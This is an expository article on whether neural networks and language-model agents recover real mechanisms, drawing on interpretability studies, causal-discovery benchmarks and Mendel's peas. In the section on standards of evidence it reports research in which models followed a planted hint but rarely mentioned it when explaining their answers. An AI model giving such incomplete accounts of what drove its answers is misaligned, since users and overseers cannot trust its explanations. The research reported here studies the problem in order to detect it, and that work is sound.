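Someone who only wants sums modulo 59 can use either network, but the difference matters once people change the network. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) trained networks to add modulo 31 and varied how training distributed corrections among the neurons. With ordinary training, the network's method of addition occupied the equivalent of about 154 of the 256 neurons in the first layer. When every neuron received corrections of equal size, it occupied the equivalent of 254.

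Both kinds of network used the same wave method, but they differed in ways that the small gap in their held-out accuracies, 99.8% and 97.6%, doesn't predict. The spread-out networks were more robust when the researchers deleted neurons at random. The concentrated ones could be made smaller, and they learned subtraction about twice as fast, largely by using their spare neurons.

For most tasks, nobody can test every input, so knowing the mechanism helps even someone who cares only about the answers. An engineer who knew that a network used the Pizza method with few circles would know to test pairs of numbers on opposite sides of a circle. A random sample might contain too few of these pairs to reveal the weakness.

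### Several explanations for one network

This use of inspection depends on finding the right explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested whether only one explanation can meet the usual standards. They trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three neurons, to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They then listed every circuit, meaning every subset of neurons and connections that could carry a signal from input to output.

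The researchers found 85 circuits that each gave all the right answers alone. On average, each circuit could be read as a chain of logical steps in about 536 ways, for a total of 45,543 explanations. The researchers also started from two candidate algorithms and searched for places in the network that behaved like the algorithms' steps when altered. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, in 159 ways altogether. The number of explanations grew quickly with the size of the network but fell when a network had to learn several logical functions at once.

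XOR has only four possible inputs, so the data rule out few explanations. Nanda and colleagues' explanation has to fit 12,769 pairs and the results of many ablations, which makes a completely different rival explanation less likely. Some of the 85 circuits may also reflect real redundant mechanisms in the network, in which case more than one description is true. Méloux and colleagues accept that having several explanations may be harmless to someone who only wants to predict or control a network, but it becomes a problem when someone presents one of them as the way the network works.

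The same problem occurs in language models. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, asked small models two-step questions, such as which villain is the uncle and opponent of the main character of *The Lion King*. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their values with those from the simpler question of who the main character is. In most cases the model then preferred the intermediate answer (here, "Simba") to the correct one ("Scar"). Random neurons never had this effect. But in 17 of the 28 cases where the answer changed, the 12 neurons included two non-overlapping groups that could each change it alone.

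Yavuz also showed how an ablation can mislead. In a model that answered questions about capital cities, setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced its preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But giving the 12 neurons the values they had for other capital questions changed almost nothing. Their activity was nearly constant, so the model needed them to be on, but there was no evidence that they carried information about Paris or Stockholm. The ablation and the comparison with random neurons alone would have suggested that they held knowledge about capitals.

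### Standards of evidence and larger models

Researchers are still proposing standards for such experiments. Eftekharizadeh (2026) argues in *What Would Falsify It?* that anyone who claims a model uses a piece of information needs a control designed specifically for that information. In the paper's experiments, a hint that an expert favoured a wrong option made three language models choose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often. The models rarely mentioned the hint when explaining their answers, and Eftekharizadeh tested whether the calculations behind the explanations still used it.

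In the model with the strongest effect, altering an internal pattern that encoded the hint clearly changed the calculation. Altering the model's internal state in a random direction had a smaller effect, which would usually count as a successful check. But when Eftekharizadeh repeated the procedure with the hints' labels scrambled, altering the resulting pattern produced 61% to 76% of the original effect, so most of the change had little to do with the hint. Another model passed the test on one measure, but the alterations compared differed in size. The experiments do not establish whether the explanations used the hint.

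*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varies seven defensible choices in the analysis of circuits and concludes that the evidence does not hold up when those choices change. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that, under its assumptions, circuits with little overlap can reproduce the same language model behaviour.

Narrower claims are easier to establish. He and colleagues worked out how many interventions it takes to support a claim about a mechanism while keeping the risk of error within a chosen limit. They applied this to seven language models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters and confirmed 220 of 223 claims. A typical claim is that some set of at most two attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between words, is enough to carry an answer. Such a claim can be true even if several sets would each be enough, so there is no need to choose between them. But it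 explains much less than a full account of how the model finds the answer.

Nanda and colleagues needed a lot of manual work to explain one small network with one task, and they warned that larger models use more and bigger circuits. In their November 2026 survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues report that knowledge of how models work still lags behind what the models can do. They consider it unclear whether current inspection methods can detect the failures that matter most for safety.

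## Hidden mechanisms in simulated worlds: testing models on new interventions

Checking whether a model has found a mechanism is hard when nobody knows the mechanism. In 2026 several research groups avoided this problem by building simulated worlds whose hidden rules they chose themselves. They asked a language model to infer the rules from data and, in most cases, tested its answer on interventions or conditions it had not seen. An example from genetics shows why more data of the same kind would not be enough.

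### Two explanations for the same peas

Gregor Mendel crossed a line of peas that had round yellow seeds with a line that had wrinkled green seeds. All the offspring had round yellow seeds. When he crossed these hybrids with each other, the next generation had round yellow, round green, wrinkled yellow and wrinkled green seeds in a ratio of about 9:3:3:1.

In modern terms, Mendel's explanation is that each plant has two copies of a gene for seed shape and two of a gene for seed colour. Each parent passes on one copy of each gene at random. A seed is wrinkled only if both its shape copies are the wrinkled kind, and green only if both its colour copies are the green kind. A hybrid has one copy of each kind for both genes, so when two hybrids are crossed, a quarter of the seeds are wrinkled and a quarter are green. If the two genes pass on independently, 3/4 × 3/4, or 9/16, of the seeds are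 round and yellow, 3/16 are round and green, 3/16 are wrinkled and yellow, and 1/16 are wrinkled and green.

McCormick (2026), in *Position*, compares this with a rival explanation without genes, in which every seed has a 3/4 chance of being round and an independent 3/4 chance of being yellow, whatever its parents were. For 6,000 seeds from the hybrid cross, both explanations predict 3,375, 1,125, 1,125 and 375 of the four types. A held-out set of such seeds, however large, would give both the same score.

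Crossing a hybrid with a wrinkled green plant distinguishes Mendel's explanation from its rival. The wrinkled green plant can pass on only wrinkled and green copies, so each seed's appearance depends on what the hybrid passes on. Mendel's explanation therefore predicts a ratio of 1:1:1:1, or 300 of each type among 1,200 seeds. The rival still predicts 9:3:3:1, or 75 wrinkled green seeds.

McCormick also proves that if two mechanisms fit the same data but answer a question differently, any method that gives a single answer will be wrong at least half the time under one of them. Suppose a method is given only the seeds from the hybrid cross and must predict the second cross. Both mechanisms produce the same data, so how often the method gives each answer doesn't depend on which mechanism is true. If it answers "1:1:1:1" 70% of the time, it is right at most 30% of the time when the other mechanism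 is true.

In a simulation, McCormick trained 60 small neural networks on the hybrid cross alone and 60 on several labelled crosses, including the one with a wrinkled green plant. All 120 networks then predicted the offspring of the wrinkled green cross. For the networks with nearly the best held-out scores, McCormick measured how far each prediction was from the group's mean, summing the differences over the four types of offspring. The average distance was 0.095 in the first set and 0.029 in the second. Closer agreement in the second set is expected, since only those networks had seen the cross in training. The distances measure only how closely the networks agree, not whether they are correct.

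### ReplaySCM: when a perfect fit is not enough

*ReplaySCM* (Batzoglou, 2026) turned this kind of test into a benchmark of 1,300 problems. Each problem has a small system of on/off variables. Some are set from outside the system, and a hidden logical formula determines each of the others. The language model gets tables of data recorded under several interventions and has to write a formula for every variable that is not set from outside. A program then runs the formulas under those interventions and under new ones, and checks only the values they produce, not how they are written.

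The table shows results on 250 problems in which the model was not given the order in which variables affect one another. The last two rows show results for conventional search programs.

| System | Fitted all training data | Also passed every held-out intervention | Share of perfect fits that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 62.8% | 29.2% | 46.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 41.6% | 16.4% | 39.4% |
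| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18.4% | 12.0% | 65.2% |
| Direct search for formulas | 90.0% | 53.6% | 59.6% |
| Graph search, then formulas | 99.6% | 62.0% | 62.3% |

Language models newer than these may well fit the data more often, but that would not solve the whole problem. The search programs fitted nearly everything, yet about four in ten of their perfect fits failed on a new intervention, because more than one set of formulas fitted the training data.

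In one of the problems, variable X5 depends on four others. It is on when two statements are both true or both false: that X3 and X6 are both on, and that at least one of X4 and X7 is on. GPT-5.4 submitted a different formula that matched every row of the training data. The four causes have 16 possible combinations, and working through them shows that the two formulas agree on 13. They differ on these three:

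| X3 | X4 | X6 | X7 | True X5 | GPT-5.4's X5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | off | off | on | off |
| on | on | off | off | off | on |
| on | on | off | on | off | on |

A held-out intervention that set X2, X3 and X6 produced the combination in the first row, and GPT-5.4's formula gave the wrong value. That combination had never occurred in the training rows for X5. The other two combinations cannot have occurred there either, because the formula fitted those rows perfectly. So even someone who knew that only these four variables matter would have had at least 2³ = 8 rules that fitted the data. Testing the first combination would leave at least four of those rules.

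Choosing the shortest formula would not have been a reliable solution. In another problem, GPT-5.4 fitted all the training data with formulas of total length 18, compared with 28 for the true ones, but one of its formulas failed under a new intervention. In a third problem, Grok 4 passed every test with formulas of total length 100, compared with 39 for the true ones. McCormick accepts that preferring simplicity often works, but considers it an assumption that researchers should state.

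Better coverage helped. For 100 of the problems, Batzoglou added training data until every relevant combination of causes had appeared and no known alternative fitted the data. Every language model answer that fitted this larger training set also passed all the held-out interventions.

### CausaLab: predicting a crystal without finding its causes

An agent may also predict well because the task needs only part of the mechanism. *CausaLab* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) places language models in a simulated laboratory where hidden equations link a crystal's properties, such as temperature and conductivity, to its resonance frequency. The agent sees some earlier measurements, runs experiments on one crystal, and then predicts the frequency of another that follows the same equations. It must also submit a causal graph.

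Yang and colleagues score the prediction and the graph separately. They score the graph with F1, which combines the share of proposed arrows that are correct with the share of true arrows the agent found. A perfect graph scores 1. The table shows GPT-5.2's results on systems with six variables.

| Evidence | Correct predictions | F1 of the graph |
|---|---|---|
| Observations only | 92% | 0.47 |
| Observations and interventions | 80% | 0.80 |

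An agent can predict the frequency from the equation for frequency alone, without knowing whether temperature affects conductivity or the other way round. Choosing the agent with more correct predictions would therefore have meant choosing the one with the much worse graph. Each figure comes from at most 50 systems with one run on each, so the 12-point difference in predictions amounts to at most about six runs, but the difference between the graphs is clearer.

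When the researchers kept the same 50 four-variable graphs but replaced the linear equations with quadratic ones, GPT-5-mini's share of correct predictions fell from 48% to 24%, although it recovered the graphs' arrows about as well as before.

An intervention in this laboratory changes a property's base value, but the property's causes still affect it. The intervention is therefore weaker than do(X = x), which fixes the value. It can still distinguish causes from effects, because the change passes only to variables downstream of the property.

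### Unsatz: programs that work and programs that match

The variables in CausaLab are given, but scientists often have to decide which variables exist. *UNSATZ* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) tests whether agents can do this in 80 simulated systems from 20 fields, including mechanics, ecology and chemical reactions. In one system, two populations live on hidden food stores. An agent has a budget for experiments. It can choose starting values, give a population a sudden push, hold it fixed for a while, or use part of the budget to measure a hidden variable. It then writes a program that describes the system, and the benchmark's software estimates the program's numerical constants.

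The hidden tests use starting values outside the normal range, interventions that the agent could not always buy, and much longer runs. In systems without randomness, a program passes if its average error on the group of tests where it does worst is below a tenth of the system's variation. Systems with randomness have a separate test of the predicted distributions.

GPT 6 Astra solved 48 of the 80 systems and Claude Fable 5.1 solved 38. Seven other models solved between 17 and 24. Each model had one attempt at each system, so the 95% confidence interval for GPT 6 Astra's success rate is 49% to 70%.

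Half of the failing programs that ran on the systems without randomness had fitted the agent's own data closely. An ecology program by DeepSeek v4.1 Flash shows how this can happen. The model revised its first program and cut the error on its own experiments by 76%, but the error on the hidden tests rose from 0.29 to 126. At the lowest feeding rate, the revised program made the second population, b, change at the rate

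−0.427b + 0.441b²

This is negative when b is below 0.97, so the population shrinks, and positive when b is above 0.97, so the population grows without limit. None of the purchased runs at that feeding rate had reached 0.97. One hidden test used a feeding rate where the threshold was 1.8 and started the population near 7.3, so the program predicted unlimited growth.

Of the failing programs, 154 did worst on the tests with unusual starting values, 145 on the long runs and only 22 on the interventions. Pushing a familiar intervention further, or observing for longer, can therefore reveal more than trying a new one.

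### Does success under new conditions track the mechanism?

In *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity*, Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski (2026) had a language model write and improve programs that predict the activity of 36 groups of neurons in a simulated zebrafish brain. The programs learned from three patterns of visual motion, and the researchers tested them on new recordings with those patterns and on a fourth pattern. They also compared each program's effective connections with the true ones in the simulation. In one search, they told the language model which connections exist but not how strong they are. The table gives the results for the program with the best validation score in each search and the medians for the top 50.

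| Programs | Error, familiar patterns | Error, new pattern | Error in connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiring unknown, best | 0.00005 | 0.13995 | 8.33 |
| Wiring unknown, median | 0.00009 | 0.00833 | 7.58 |
| Wiring known, best | 0.00001 | 0.00027 | 0.26 |
| Wiring known, median | 0.00004 | 0.00030 | 0.34 |

Lueckmann and colleagues suggest that a low error on the new pattern is strong evidence that a program has learned the right mechanism. The comparison between the two searches supports this, although the second search was given the wiring, which is part of the answer. The evidence is much weaker within the first search, where the median error on the new pattern was 17 times lower than the best-scoring program's error, yet the connections were nearly as wrong. Lueckmann and colleagues do not report how closely the two errors correlate across programs.

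A much smaller study found that an AI agent can predict well without identifying the right mechanism, and can also identify the right mechanism but predict poorly. Chauhan (2026), in *Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?*, gave an agent data from worlds with slightly altered laws, such as gravity that weakens with distance to the power 2.3 instead of 2. Chauhan had graded only 22 of the 60 planned runs, all with the same kind of agent, and only two of these used the familiar laws. The study therefore cannot show whether knowledge of the familiar laws misled the agent.

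Of the 20 graded runs with altered laws, 8 predicted well and 5 recovered the law. For air resistance, all five runs predicted well but only one found the right law. In one of the other four, the agent estimated an exponent of about 1.54, close to the true 1.6, but chose the familiar exponent of 1 because it was simpler. For gravity, four of five runs found the right law but only one predicted well, probably because small errors in the constants build up over many orbits. A failed long forecast therefore does not prove that the law is wrong.

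### Choosing the next experiment

An experimenter who has several explanations should choose an experiment on which they disagree. Guo (2026), in *MECHVAR*, uses a score for this that, under Guo's assumptions, ranks experiments in the same way as a criterion that George Box and William Hill proposed in 1967:

score(e) = Σₕ p(h) (mₕ(e) − m̄(e))²

Here p(h) is the current probability of explanation h, mₕ(e) is the result h predicts for experiment e, and m̄(e) is the average prediction, weighted by p(h). The score is zero when all the explanations predict the same result. It assumes that measurement noise is equally large in every experiment.

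The table applies it to the peas, with both explanations equally probable and the share of wrinkled green seeds as the result.

| Cross | Mendel | Fixed chances | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two hybrids | 1/16 | 1/16 | 0 |
| Hybrid and wrinkled green | 1/4 | 1/16 | 0.009 |
| Two wrinkled green plants | 1 | 1/16 | 0.220 |

The best choice for testing Mendel's explanation against this rival is to cross two wrinkled green plants. Mendel's explanation predicts that all their seeds will be wrinkled and green, while the rival predicts that 15 in 16 will look different. The best choice can change if the experimenter thinks of other rivals. Suppose that under a third explanation, wrinkled green plants still produce only their own kind, but a cross between a hybrid and any other plant gives a 9:3:3:1 ratio. Crossing two wrinkled green plants cannot distinguish this explanation from Mendel's, but the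 second cross can.

Guo tested the score on classifiers of handwritten digits that relied to different degrees on the digit and on two planted shortcuts. There were six possible mechanisms and seven possible experiments, such as removing or reversing a shortcut. After one experiment, choosing the experiment by disagreement identified the right mechanism in 88.7% of 150 cases, compared with 62.0% for choosing the one with the highest expected accuracy.

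Trying to confirm the favourite explanation is a less serious mistake. In 1,250 simulated tasks where the planner's predictions were inaccurate, a method that compared the favourite with the average of its rivals was right 91.1% of the time after four experiments. Choosing experiments by disagreement was right 94.3% of the time, and choosing them at random 75.3%. When the predictions were accurate, the first two methods did almost equally well.

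Agents often stop experimenting too early. In CausaLab, successful and failed runs both used only about half of the interventions they were allowed, and the failed runs often ended with equations that contradicted the agent's own data. Asking GPT-5-mini to check its answer against its data raised its success on four-variable systems from 48% to 60%. Yang and colleagues also gave this model a well-chosen series of interventions instead of letting it choose. The share of its predictions that were correct rose to 90%, but the causal graphs it inferred got worse. They conclude that ready-made experiments don't replace choosing one's own, though one small model is limited evidence for this.

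Good experiments also help little if the right explanation is not among those considered. For each of the 490 failed attempts in Unsatz, Ji and colleagues fitted the constants of the true program to the agent's data. The fitted program passed the hidden tests in 55% of cases, so in those the agent already had enough data. When they refitted GPT's programs to the data of agents that had failed where GPT succeeded, the programs passed in 193 of 210 cases. The failing agents' programs, refitted to GPT's data, passed in only 11 of 197. Those agents mostly needed better ideas about the system. Guo's method does not supply any, because it starts from a complete list of explanations and experiments.

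### Whether a different program has found the mechanism

Of the 720 final attempts in Unsatz, 230 passed the hidden tests. Only six of the passing programs had the same terms as the true program, apart from names and constants. Of the other 224 programs, 171 had the right dependency graph, which shows which variables directly affect which. Another 28 had extra or missing dependencies, and 25 had the wrong number of hidden variables.

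Some of these differences may be only in how the formula is written. The expressions x(1 − y) and x − xy, for example, give the same result for every intervention, so there is no reason to call only one of them the mechanism. But 105 of the 230 passing programs must be approximations, because the true program used a function, such as an exponential or a hyperbolic tangent, that the agent's program could not reproduce exactly.

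An approximation can be accurate in one range and badly wrong in another. For example, x − x³/3 is very close to the hyperbolic tangent of x when x is small. At x = 0.3, both are about 0.291. At x = 2, the hyperbolic tangent is 0.96 and the approximation is −0.67. A program that used the approximation would pass any test that used only small values of x.

Programs with the wrong dependencies are harder to accept as the mechanism. In the true ecology system, each population uses up the other's food. GPT 6 Astra's program passed with an error of 0.091, even though both populations use up both foods in it. The program can probably predict reliably how the populations respond to more feeding within the tested range, but it is wrong about which population eats what.

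McCormick agrees that two mechanisms are equivalent for a particular question if they answer it the same way, but warns against accepting everything else about the one we choose. This seems the right standard for Unsatz. A pass supports a program's predictions for interventions like those in the tests, but is weaker evidence that its parts are right. The dependency graph was right in 77% of passing programs and 43% of failing ones. In one network of twelve variables, GPT and DeepSeek both found all sixteen connections, but DeepSeek's error was 0.97, compared with 0.094 for GPT, because DeepSeek had used linear equations.

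### Why some rivals always remain

Interventions can answer questions that observation leaves open, such as whether a training programme raises earnings. In a small system of on/off variables, an experimenter could test every combination and learn the response to each, provided that no hidden variable matters and the rules do not change. But each extra variable doubles the number of combinations, so 20 variables have more than a million.

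With quantities that vary continuously, testing everything is impossible. Suppose an experimenter has measured a drug's effect at doses of 1, 2 and 3, and the curve f(x) fits all three results. Then so does

f(x) + c(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3)

for any number c, because the added term is zero at all three doses. At a dose of 4 the two curves differ by 6c. Measuring the effect there would fix c, but multiplying the added term by (x − 4) would produce a new set of rivals. Most of these curves are implausible, and an experimenter can reject them by assuming that the effect changes smoothly or that the dose never reverses it. The measurements alone do not justify those assumptions.

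Other rival mechanisms give the same output for every input, as the two algorithms for modular addition did. In Mendel's peas, the genes for shape and colour would be inherited independently if they were on different chromosomes, but also if they were far enough apart on the same one, because paired chromosomes exchange segments when a plant forms pollen and egg cells. Both arrangements would give the same ratios of shape and colour in every cross, so a breeder would have to measure something else to tell them apart, such as the inheritance of genes that lie between the two.
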